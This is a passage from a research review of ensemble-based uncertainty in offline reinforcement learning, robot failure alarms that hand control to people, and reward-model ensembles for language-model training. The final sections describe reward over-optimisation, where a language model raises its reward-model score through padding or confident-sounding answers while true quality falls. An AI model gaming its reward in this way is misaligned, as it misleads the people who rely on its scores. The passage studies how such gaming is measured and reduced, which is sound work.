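They tested the explanation in a small two-dimensional world where they knew the correct values. Simulated runs lasted 10 steps, while real episodes lasted 30. The policy improved at first, then drifted towards the edge and eventually stopped responding to the reward, while its value estimates grew without limit. Inserting the correct values only at edge-of-reach states solved the problem completely, although it affected just 0.4% of the states seen in training. This is unusually direct causal evidence for the subject. The benchmark evidence is less direct but still strong. The dynamics model's predictions could explain the exploding values there only if they included rewards of around $10^8$, but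 rewards in the simulated runs stayed below 10.

RAVL drops the penalty on the dynamics model and instead trains an ensemble of value models. It uses the lowest estimate as the target, as SAC-N does, and adds EDAC's diversity term. In the small world, the value models disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, so taking the minimum lowered the estimates where needed.

The same pessimism restricts RAVL less than EDAC. EDAC trains only on recorded actions, so its value models tend to disagree about any action that differs much from them. RAVL's simulated runs follow the current policy and provide training data for the actions it proposes, so large disagreement remains mainly in situations that the runs reach too late to provide training data for. With learned dynamics models, RAVL averaged 77.3 on 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 76.0 for EDAC and 80.0 for MOBILE.

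Given these results, the 2021 correlations are still good evidence that the spread of dynamics models follows model error, but they don't establish that this is why penalized methods score well. Sims and colleagues found that the usual dynamics penalties correlate with the spread of RAVL's value models, probably because both grow with distance from the records. A penalty meant for model error could therefore improve returns largely by keeping the policy away from untrained values.

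Sims and colleagues note that dynamics models for the benchmark robots are already very accurate, so the value problem dominates. They suggest combining the two kinds of penalty for systems that are harder to model, where errors in the dynamics model could matter too.

### Value estimates against true returns

A direct test for value models would record the ensemble's spread for many actions, run the policy to find each action's true return, and correlate the spread with the error. The comparison at edge-of-reach states is close to this, but it only contrasts two groups of states and doesn't relate the size of the spread to that of the error. Two studies from 2026 check value estimates against known values, but both concern learners that can keep interacting with the environment, so their results may not hold in the offline setting.

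Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, studied a simulated bus line with 22 stops, random passenger arrivals and random traffic. The policy decides how long each bus waits at a stop, so that buses don't bunch together. In one experiment, they trained ten value models towards either the lowest or the mean of the models' estimates, and kept everything else the same. They then compared the estimates with the policies' actual returns.

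On average, the estimates were 673 too low with the minimum and 16 too high with the mean. The mean also gave higher returns, and both results held in all three pairs of training runs. The minimum equals the mean minus a deduction that can't be negative, so it improves accuracy only if the mean is too high. Here the mean was only slightly too high, so almost all of the deduction was error.

This is a weak argument against pessimism in offline learning, because the bus learner can correct an overestimate by trying the action. An average error of 16 could also result from large errors in opposite directions that cancel out.

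Zhang and colleagues also plotted estimation error against how unusual a situation was, and their ensemble did well in rare situations. But before calculating the errors, they rescaled each method's estimates to match the mean and standard deviation of the true returns, then used whichever member was closest to the true return in each situation. The first step removes errors of scale, and the second requires knowing the true return. They say that this measures what an ensemble could represent, not its calibration. On four simulated robots, they repeated the calculation without choosing the best member. For all six methods compared, the members' mean estimate had a slightly lower error than either the lower bound or the minimum, based on one training run per method. Some loss of accuracy is expected from a lower bound, since it is meant to be low.

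They did not report whether situations with a larger spread had larger errors, which is what a warning signal requires.

The second study is the CARE-VI paper by Zou and colleagues. CARE-VI's fixed floor under the uncertainty passed all the paper's checks, but those checks used artificial Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same size as the floor, rather than the errors of trained value models. Zou and colleagues also built a one-dimensional problem in which the true value of action $a$ is $1-a^2$, so the best action is 0. They gave two value models a false peak at 0.55, with height 0.45 in one and 0.225 in the other, and added a little noise.

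Without noise, the true value of the action at 0.55 is about 0.70, and the two models estimate it at 1.15 and 0.92. A learner that uses only the first model picks this action, because the best action scores only 1. The mean of the two estimates is 1.04, still too high. Subtracting the difference between them, 0.225, lowers the score to 0.81, so the best action ranks first. In the experiment, ranking by this score brought the chosen actions much closer to 0.

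The success depends on the two false peaks having different heights. Equal peaks would be a shared error, and the experiment doesn't measure how often real value models share errors.

### Rescaling the spread with held-out records

An offline learner can't run the simulator, but it can set some records aside and check how well its value models fit them. *UNIQ* (June 2026) uses this idea to put disagreement on a common scale, because a spread of 5 may be large in one task and trivial in another.

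The method trains a small ensemble to estimate $V(s)$, the value of being in situation $s$, and keeps 20% of the records out of training. For each held-out record it computes the residual

$$\alpha=\left|\,r+\gamma\bar V(s')-\bar V(s)\,\right|,$$

where $\bar V$ is the ensemble's mean. This is the gap between the value of a situation and the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The method finds the threshold $\hat q$ that about 90% of the residuals stay below, and divides the ensemble's spread by it. If $\hat q$ is 10, a spread of 5 becomes 0.5.

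The rescaled spread then sets how optimistic the value estimate may be. The estimate moves close to the value of the best recorded actions when the spread is small, and towards their average when it is large. The method recalculates $\hat q$ every 5,000 training steps as the value models change.

A standard result, split conformal prediction, guarantees that a new record's residual will stay below $\hat q$ with a probability of at least 90%, whatever the shape of the errors. It assumes that the new record is exchangeable with the held-out ones, roughly meaning that it comes from the same source and could have appeared anywhere among them. A new policy breaks this assumption when it reaches situations that the old decision-makers avoided, which is where a cautious system most needs the warning.

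The residual is also a poor substitute for the error in a value. Suppose every value estimate is too high by 100 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The term $\gamma\bar V(s')$ is then 99 too high and $\bar V(s)$ is 100 too high, so the residual changes by at most 1. Estimates can therefore be nearly consistent with each other and still be badly wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover the spread either, because the spread is a different quantity from the residual. *UNIQ* describes $\hat q$ as a scale factor for the task, not a guarantee for each situation. Dividing every spread by the same number also can't improve the ranking of situations.

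The method averaged 85.2 on the nine locomotion datasets in the earlier comparison of scores, well below EDAC. On every dataset it beat IQL, which it builds on, by 0.1 to 8.1 points. By the paper's estimate, EDAC needs about ten times as much memory as the method.

The evidence that rescaling produced these gains is weak. The main comparison also changed the weight of the separate penalty that the method subtracts from its targets. On Hopper's medium-replay data, the full version scored 59.3 with a penalty weight of 0, and the version without rescaling scored 16.1 with a weight of 1. With a weight of 1, the full version scored only 13.7. Across the four datasets in the test, rescaling raised the score by about 3 points when both versions used the same weight, in a single training run. A version with only one member at each level of optimism, which has no disagreement to rescale, averaged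 59.1, compared with 59.4 for the full method with its weight chosen for each dataset.

### Averaging instead of pessimism

The approaches described so far penalize actions on which the ensemble disagrees. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, argue that this is often unnecessary. They treat an ensemble of dynamics models as a sample of plausible worlds and train the policy for the highest average return across them. The policy also has a memory of the current episode, so it can adapt as results indicate which of these worlds it is in.

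The simplest example has two slot machines, with records only for the first, which pays out half the time. Models trained on these records agree about the first machine and differ widely about the second. A policy with a large enough penalty for disagreement always plays the first. A policy trained on the average across the models learns to try the second machine briefly and keep whichever is better. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, the cautious policy wins about 50 times in 100 plays and the adaptive one wins nearly 90. If the second machine pays out only 10% of the time, the adaptive policy loses about two wins by trying it five times.

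The example is fair, but it favors their position because the policy gets a hundred attempts with immediate feedback on each, and a bad choice does almost no harm.

Removing the penalty on a robot brings back the overestimated values, and the proposed cure is surprising. Most methods keep simulated runs short in order to limit model error. Ni and colleagues make them very long. A run of $H$ steps gives the target

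$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_{j+1}+\gamma^H Q,$$

in which $\hat r_{j+1}$ are the predicted rewards and $Q$ is the value model's estimate at the end of the run. With $\gamma=0.99$, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. A long run therefore relies on the dynamics model's rewards and very little on a value that may never have had any training, which is the weak point that Sims and colleagues identified.

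This method still uses disagreement to decide when to stop a run. A run stops when the dynamics models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. On one HalfCheetah dataset, their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the error that had built up during a run, similar to the better results from 2021. Stopping sooner, at the level of disagreement that 90% of the recorded data stay below, reduced the average score on 12 locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5, because short runs brought the overestimation back.

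The method uses 100 dynamics models, and with only five the same average was 65.9. Its overall results are respectable but don't beat the best pessimistic methods on average:

| Benchmark | Averaging over 100 models | Best pessimistic method with a dynamics model |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
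| Ant mazes (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

It had the best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. It did relatively well on data from poor policies, where it was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets, and on medium-quality data with fairly broad coverage, where it was among the best on 5 of 7. On medium-quality data with narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 of 15.

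Adding a penalty back to the same system tests pessimism more fairly than comparing the system with other people's methods. A mild penalty made almost no difference to the locomotion average (80.4 against 80.1), and a heavy one reduced it to 57.4. The effect varied greatly between datasets. A penalty raised the score on Hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8, but in the ant mazes every penalty that Ni and colleagues tried made the results worse. So a penalty isn't always necessary, and the right amount depends on the data and is hard to know in advance. Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for each dataset by testing finished policies in the true simulator, which is common on these benchmarks but impossible for someone who has only recorded data.

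They recommend their method where the data are poor or moderately broad and the system can safely adapt after deployment. For safety-critical uses they suggest putting the penalty back.

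## Ensembles that predict failure and hand over control

An ensemble can also be used only to raise an alarm, so that a person or a trusted fallback takes over, without influencing which action the robot chooses before then. An alarm can work with a less accurate spread than a lower bound score needs, because the spread only has to be larger before failures than at other times. But errors and failures don't always occur together. A robot can badly misjudge the value of a movement and still finish its task, and it can fail at a movement that every model judged alike.

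### True alarms, false alarms and their cost

An alarm goes off when a score, such as the ensemble's spread, exceeds a threshold. The true alarm rate is the share of failures that an alarm precedes, and the false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that an alarm interrupts. Lowering the threshold raises both. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. Random alarms give a diagonal line. A perfect score gives a curve through the top left corner, where an alarm precedes every failure and interrupts no successful runs. The area under the curve (AUC), which Lu and colleagues used for their dynamics models, is 0.5 for random alarms and 1 for a perfect score.

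The curve doesn't show which threshold to use, because that depends on how common failures are and how much harm an interruption does. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs would fail and a person who answers an alarm always prevents the failure. A strict threshold catches 30 failures and interrupts 19 good runs. A loose one catches 45 and interrupts 285. With a penalty of 100 for each missed failure and 1 for each interruption, including those that prevent failures, the total is 2,049 for the strict threshold and 830 for the loose one. If the penalty for an interruption is 20, the totals are 2,980 and 7,100, and the strict threshold is better.

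A false alarm rate can be much higher when counted per run than per step. False alarms on 1% of steps would interrupt 63% of 100-step runs if they were independent. Real alarms tend to come in clusters, so the share would probably be lower.

### Catastrophes in unseen game levels

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested ensembles both for choosing better actions and as a warning signal. The agents learned by trial and error in a simulator, where falling into lava did no real harm, rather than from fixed records. They trained on a limited number of levels and then had to play new ones.

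The simplest levels were five-by-five grids with one lava square and one goal. After training on 1,000 grids, an agent with a single value network still ran into lava on new ones. Averaging the estimates of nine networks with different random starts reduced these failures significantly. In one grid, one of the nine networks gave the step into the lava the highest value, but the average was highest for a different step. A separate network that blocked deadly steps also helped, but with more than 100 training grids, the agent reached the goal less often with this blocker than without it, probably because it blocked too many harmless steps.

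The results were worse in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every hazard except lava and trained five agents separately on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Neither averaging the five agents' outputs nor taking a majority vote helped significantly. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the fatal decision comes a few steps before the agent lands in the lava, and the agent can't correct a bad jump in mid-air.

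Each agent also had a value model, and Kenton and colleagues combined the five estimates into an alarm score

$$U=\alpha\mu+\beta\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the spread, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The mean is informative by itself, since a value model that has learned about lava should give a low estimate just before a fall. On 1,000 new levels, after training on only 10, including the spread improved prediction of a catastrophe one step ahead. The benefit shrank when the prediction covered the next ten steps, and also when the agents had trained on more levels.

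A warning one step before the lava often comes too late, because the agent is already in mid-air and a person who takes over then can't save it. The alarm would have to come before the jump, but the spread helped less when the warning had to come earlier.

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, used predictions of catastrophe to choose actions rather than to call for help. They trained an ensemble of dynamics models across many simulated environments, such as ones with poles of different lengths to balance, along with models that predict whether a situation is catastrophic. In a new environment, their planner subtracts a multiple of the predicted chance of catastrophe from each plan's reward. A second version averages only the worst half of the predicted outcomes. Across four simulated settings, the method earned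 more reward with fewer failures than the alternatives. However, the models' training data included catastrophes, and the records of competent people may contain very few.

### Handing control to an expert

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. A small mistake can take the policy into a situation the expert never met, where its next mistake is likely to be larger. The DAgger method lets the novice policy act, records what the expert would have done in each situation, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. However, the novice may crash while collecting this data.

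Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used an ensemble of policies to decide who acts. The novice's action is the mean of the members' actions, and it has to pass two tests:

- Under the doubt rule, the variance of the members' actions must not exceed a threshold $\chi$.
- Under the discrepancy rule, the squared distance between the novice's action and the expert's must not exceed a threshold $\tau$.

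If either test fails, the expert acts. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still uses this method as its baseline. Only the doubt rule works without knowing the expert's action, so only it could serve as an alarm once the expert has stopped watching.

Menda and colleagues compared the rules on a simulated pendulum, using ten networks. They set the thresholds so that both rules let the novice act in the same share of situations. The doubt rule kept the novice close to situations in the data. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered situations, some dangerous, where its action matched the expert's by chance.

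They then fixed the thresholds in advance and ran 30 repetitions of six training rounds. The doubt rule produced no failures, while two versions of the discrepancy rule produced some. Zero failures in 180 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%, if the runs were independent. The doubt rule also let the novice act in a far smaller range of situations, which may account for part of its safety. It still trained the better novice. On the simulated HalfCheetah robot, with five networks, it again trained a better novice for the same loss in the joint performance of novice and expert.

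The doubt rule treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous, which makes sense if the expert stays well away from danger. But Menda and colleagues point out that some tasks force the expert to pass close to danger frequently, so dangerous situations become familiar too. They offered no method for choosing the thresholds, and they assumed that the expert has one main way of doing the task. Their method has no safety guarantee like the one in Cohen and Hutter's mentor theorem.

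### Tasks with several good solutions

That last assumption often fails. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) gives the example of two equally good routes around a circle. Where the routes split, some ensemble members go one way and some the other, so the spread is large even though the data cover the situation well.

One study compared an ensemble of five policies with a signal from a single policy. All the policies were diffusion models, which are trained to recover an expert's action from a copy with random noise added. To check a proposed action, the single-policy system adds noise to it and measures the policy's error in removing that noise. When the training data contain two routes for the same task, actions along either route should pass this check. The system calls the expert when, for one or two steps in a row, the error exceeds a high percentile of the errors on the training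 data.

The table gives the share of runs in which each method called the expert. Each task had 100 simulated runs, with policies trained to succeed about half the time.

| Task | Ensemble, failed runs | Ensemble, successful runs | Single policy, failed runs | Single policy, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 81% | 69% | 88% | 23% |
| Pushing, one expert | 100% | 89% | 83% | 8% |
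| Pushing, two experts | 29% | 10% | 100% | 48% |

In the last task, the two experts turned the object in opposite directions. The ensemble raised fewer true and false alarms there and missed 71% of the failures, although more false alarms might have been expected. Lee and colleagues think the varied training data caused this. The ensemble's threshold is set from its spread on those data. That spread was already large where the experts' plans diverged, so unfamiliar situations no longer stood out.

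Each pair of rates is one point on an ROC curve, and the ensemble might have done better at another threshold. But on the first two tasks it called the expert only 11 or 12 percentage points more often in failed runs than in successful ones, which isn't much better than calling at random. The ensemble also did badly at plugging in a charger, although the published alarm rates and accuracy for that task are inconsistent.

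### Driving by the least favourable model

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble of imitation models to look for a safer plan before handing over control. They trained the models on recorded drives from one simulated town. A plan $y$ is a sequence of future positions, and model $k$ gives it a probability $q_k(y\mid x)$ of coming from the expert, given what the car observes, $x$. Robust Imitative Planning (RIP) searches for the plan with the highest value of

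$$\min_k \log q_k(y\mid x)+\log p(\text{goal}\mid y).$$

The second term raises the score of plans that end near the destination. Because of the minimum, a single model that assigns a plan a very low likelihood can rule it out. Another version of RIP averages the logarithms instead of taking the minimum.

Filos and colleagues tested RIP in heavy traffic and on kinds of road that the training town lacked. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the destination without an accident or traffic violation.

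| Scene | One model | Most favourable model | Average | Least favourable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74 | 69 | 84 | 87 |
| Hills | 70 | 75 | 98 | 88 |
| Busy town | 47 | 51 | 65 | 63 |
| Roundabouts | 20 | 6 | 38 | 42 |

The average did about as well as the minimum. This makes sense because an average of logarithms also penalizes a plan if just one model gives it a probability near zero. If three models give a plan probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001, the average logarithm is −3.14. A plan that gets 0.1 from all three scores −2.30 and ranks higher.

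Roundabouts defeated every version, and even the best one failed in 58% of runs.

To test disagreement as a warning, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crash scenes for each method. They recorded the variance of the models' log-probabilities for the chosen plan four seconds before the crash, which would give a driver some time to react. They found that this variance was a useful warning but that a single model's own probability for its plan did not predict the crashes. They showed the result in a chart and gave no false alarm rate. The measure's success is slightly puzzling, since a similar statistic ranked errors poorly in Lu and colleagues' tests of dynamics models.

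In some scenes RIP's uncertainty was high but the planner still didn't find a safe way through. A variant called AdaRIP signals the driver to take over when the variance exceeds a threshold, then trains on what the driver does. Engineers set the threshold using separate data to keep missed failures at a chosen level. In the tests, the simulator's autopilot acted as the driver, and success rates rose with the number of demonstrations. Filos and colleagues warn that the models can lose earlier skills as they learn new ones.

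### Falling back on imitation

The fallback can also be another policy. Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained two policies on the same fixed records. One learned by reinforcement learning with ten value models, and the other imitated the recorded actions. At each step, the system takes the first policy's action $a_{\text{RL}}$ only if

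$$\text{median}\,Q(s,a_{\text{RL}})-f\,\sigma(s,a_{\text{RL}})\;\ge\;\text{median}\,Q(s,a_{\text{BC}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the value models and $a_{\text{BC}}$ is the imitator's action. This is a lower bound score in the role of a deferral rule. If the value models rate $a_{\text{RL}}$ at 8 with a spread of 1.5 and $a_{\text{BC}}$ at 6, the system takes $a_{\text{RL}}$ when $f=1$ and falls back on imitation when $f=2$. Neggatu and colleagues make $f$ larger when the recorded runs all earned similar returns, which suggests that the data cover a narrow range of behaviour.

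| Dataset | Imitation alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.6 | 75.5 | 94.7 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.2 | 26.7 | 105.4 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.6 | 5.3 | 37.8 |
| Large ant maze, diverse | 0 | 0 | 49.7 |

The maze result is striking. Neither policy ever reached the goal alone, but together they reached it in about half of the attempts.

On Hopper's expert data, falling back at every step would have scored 110.6, so the switching rule chose the wrong policy too often. Neggatu and colleagues observed that the narrow data made the ensemble overconfident. The value models' disagreement no longer reliably indicated which actions lay outside the data, and the system kept taking bad ones. A fixed value of $f$ did even worse, scoring 25. Neggatu and colleagues suggest that EDAC's diversity term could help, though it would add computation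 and reduce scores on other datasets.

This failure is worrying for anyone who wants to learn from careful professionals, because their records may be just as narrow, and value models trained on those records won't necessarily disagree about bad actions.

### Warnings for large robot policies

Vision-language-action models are large robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They are expensive to train, so a second one is worth training only if it gives a much better warning.

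*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) proposes velocity-field disagreement (VFD), a measure for policies that turn random noise into an action through a series of small steps. At each step, VFD compares the directions in which two separately trained policies would move the unfinished action. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) compared VFD with their own measure, which needs only one policy and checks how far that policy's internal representation of a scene lies from those of its training demonstrations. They tested two versions of their measure, which read different parts of the policy, on ten simulated household tasks.

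VFD was good at ranking whole tasks by how often the policy failed. A task's average disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policy's failure rate, and the better single-policy version reached 0.77. But counting the training demonstrations for each task gave 0.82. Keller and colleagues conclude that a score can do well on this kind of test mainly by reflecting which tasks the demonstrations cover. Such a score is still useful where nobody can count demonstrations, as with a new task.

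Predicting which attempts at a given task would fail was much harder. From the starting scene, VFD had an AUC of 0.55, and the better single-policy version had 0.61. Some of this difficulty is unavoidable, because no score computed from the starting scene can predict differences between repeated runs from that scene. These differences accounted for 44% of the variation in outcomes after the policy had trained on extra demonstrations.

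Keller and colleagues also measured how much work an alarm would save. They passed the most uncertain cases to a stronger policy that stood in for a human helper. The weaker policy could handle 21% of cases with VFD, and 30% with the better single-policy version, while overall success stayed within two percentage points of the stronger policy's success rate alone. Referring 79% of cases, as with VFD, saves little work, although the weaker policy failed more than half the time here.

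They then changed the starting scenes on purpose and measured how well VFD separated changed scenes from unchanged ones.

| Change | AUC of VFD |
|---|---|
| Wrist camera blacked out | 1.00 |
| Instruction strongly paraphrased | 0.95 |
| One typo in a word that doesn't name an object | 0.82 |
| Three quarters of the target hidden from the main camera | 0.60 |
| Target rotated by 90° | 0.59 |

Two policies can therefore disagree noticeably over a typo but hardly at all over a partly hidden target. Unfamiliar scenes also aren't always harmful. Handing over control doesn't always help either, since the stronger policy succeeded 9 percentage points less often than the weaker one when the target was partly hidden.

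Disagreement was more useful when the scene changes made a real difference to success. Across normal and changed scenes, VFD's AUC for predicting failures within a task rose to 0.75, and the better single-policy version reached 0.79. The faster single-policy version reached 0.76 and scored a set of scenes in about a fiftieth of VFD's time. On this evidence, a second policy is hard to justify as an alarm, though the experiments covered one fairly small model in one simulator.

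Many other detectors also work with a single policy. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on a policy's internal features during successful and failed runs, then applies it to new tasks. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that collecting failures is costly and can be unsafe. It instead makes small changes to one policy's weights and measures how much the resulting actions disagree, which approximates an ensemble without training several policies. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) also need no recorded failures, because they set their alarms using only successful runs. This can control the false alarm rate if later successes resemble the earlier ones, but it can't determine how many failures the alarm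 will miss.

Simple signals sometimes predict failure well. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (2026) reports that the rate at which a robot reverses direction predicted failure with an AUC of 0.93 for one type of policy and 0.79 for a diffusion policy. Movement jerkiness had an AUC of 0.88 for the first type but 0.41 for the diffusion policy, which is worse than chance. An engineer therefore has to test an alarm on the type of policy it will monitor.

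Comparisons between detectors can easily mislead because successful runs usually end when the task is done, while failing runs continue until time runs out. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a simple count of how often the policy had replanned separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of 0.999. The count is almost useless as an early warning, since it only becomes high after a successful run would have ended. A detector that adds up disagreement over a whole run gets an inflated score for the same reason, so the study compares its detectors over only the first five replanning steps.

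Results from physical robots are still uncertain. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.84 (95% interval 0.64 to 1.00) on a real robot for a monitor that reads one policy's internal features. The monitor raised a false alarm in one of only eight successful runs (13%).

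## Reward-model ensembles for language models

To train a language model on human preferences, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model on these comparisons to score any answer. They then adjust the language model, which is the policy here, so that its answers score highly. The language model can write any number of new answers, but people have compared only a fixed set, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest, much as a value model trained on a robot's old records has to extrapolate to actions that nobody took.

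### How the score can rise while quality falls

A reward model usually learns from the assumption that a person prefers answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_2)-r(y_1))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

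The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning, often with the PPO algorithm, changes the language model's weights instead. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. If the better answers in the comparisons were usually longer, for example, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model can then raise its score by padding. Long, empty answers are the equivalent of unsupported actions, because they were rare in the comparisons and the reward model had little chance to learn that they are bad.

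*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which a higher score from the reward model means lower true quality. Asking people to rate answers throughout a long training run is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead, both to label the comparisons used to train smaller reward models and to score the optimised answers. The gold model's scores rose at first and later fell.

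The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its answer probabilities and those of the starting model. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning is roughly

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and is back to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem.

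Developers often reduce the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, which keeps the two close. This discourages good changes as well as bad ones, as does keeping a robot's policy close to the recorded actions. An ensemble might be more selective about which changes it discourages.

### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ that $k$ reward models give to one answer:

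- The mean is $\bar R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i$.
- The worst case is $\min_i R_i$.
- The penalised mean is $\bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2$.

The penalised mean resembles the lower bound score, but it subtracts the variance instead of the standard deviation.

Reward models need a common zero point before an ensemble can take the minimum of their scores. Human comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to all of one member's scores for that prompt would fit the data equally well. If one member's scores are 10 points lower than everyone else's, the minimum is always that member's score, and the other members have no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

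Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the members with low scores but pays a price for departing from equal weights. The resulting score is

$$-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ now sets the adversary's price. A very high price gives the mean and a very low one gives the minimum. In between, the formula is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, and this is exact if the uncertainty about the reward follows a normal distribution.

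Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| $\beta$ | Full formula | Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.20 |

The last value is lower than any member's score, so no weighting of the ten scores could produce it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the full formula. But they calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%, so the penalty on any one answer is very rough. They suggest using the same $\beta$ for the KL penalty, so that developers wouldn't have to tune $\lambda$. This works only if the size of the spread matches the real uncertainty, which their theoretical paper doesn't test.

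### A weak link between disagreement and error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between reward models tracks their errors. They built each reward model in the ensemble from a copy of the same pretrained language model, gave it a new, randomly initialized final layer, and trained it on a random half of the comparisons.

They first used disagreement to choose training examples. If disagreement shows where data are lacking, human judgements on the cases with the most disagreement should improve the model most. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and selected the one on which the ensemble members disagreed most, until it had 4,096. The resulting reward models were not significantly more accurate than models trained on a random selection. Two other selection rules did no better.

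This could have happened because all the comparisons were about equally useful, so Gleave and Irving also measured the errors. They trained one model on all the human comparisons, treated its probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on part of the data with labels drawn from those probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 means that ranking two random cases by disagreement puts them in the right order of error about 62% of the time, by the conversion used earlier for dynamics models, where the best result was 81%.

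The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, meaning they closely matched how often people preferred a summary, but disagreement among the members wasn't a good guide to which predictions were wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Their evidence covers a single task and includes no summaries from a policy trained to exploit these reward models. Disagreement might be more informative on text from such a policy, where errors are larger.

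### Less over-optimisation with five reward models

Coste and colleagues ran that kind of test with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a language model of 1.4 billion, and, in the main experiments, reward models of only 44 million each. They trained five reward models on the same 46,000 prompts, each with a different randomly initialized final layer and data order. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels because human raters often disagree about that much.

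The best-of-$n$ experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by 70 to 75% with flipped labels. The worst case and the penalised mean showed no over-optimisation. The plain mean over-optimised with flipped labels, but without them it gained about as much as the other two rules. Much of the benefit without flipped labels therefore probably came from averaging out individual models' errors.

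Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited its performance.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during training. With flipped labels, the variance among the reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalised mean. This is good evidence that ordinary training pushes a policy towards answers on which the reward models disagree, and that penalising disagreement largely prevents this.

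These results may be somewhat worse with real people, because the gold model is itself a reward model. If it shares a flaw with the five small ones, such as scoring confident-sounding answers too highly, answers that exploit the flaw count as good in the experiment.

Ensembles that need less compute may also be enough to reduce over-optimisation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found less over-optimisation with three output heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model than with a single head, as measured with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

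### Different pretraining and shared failures

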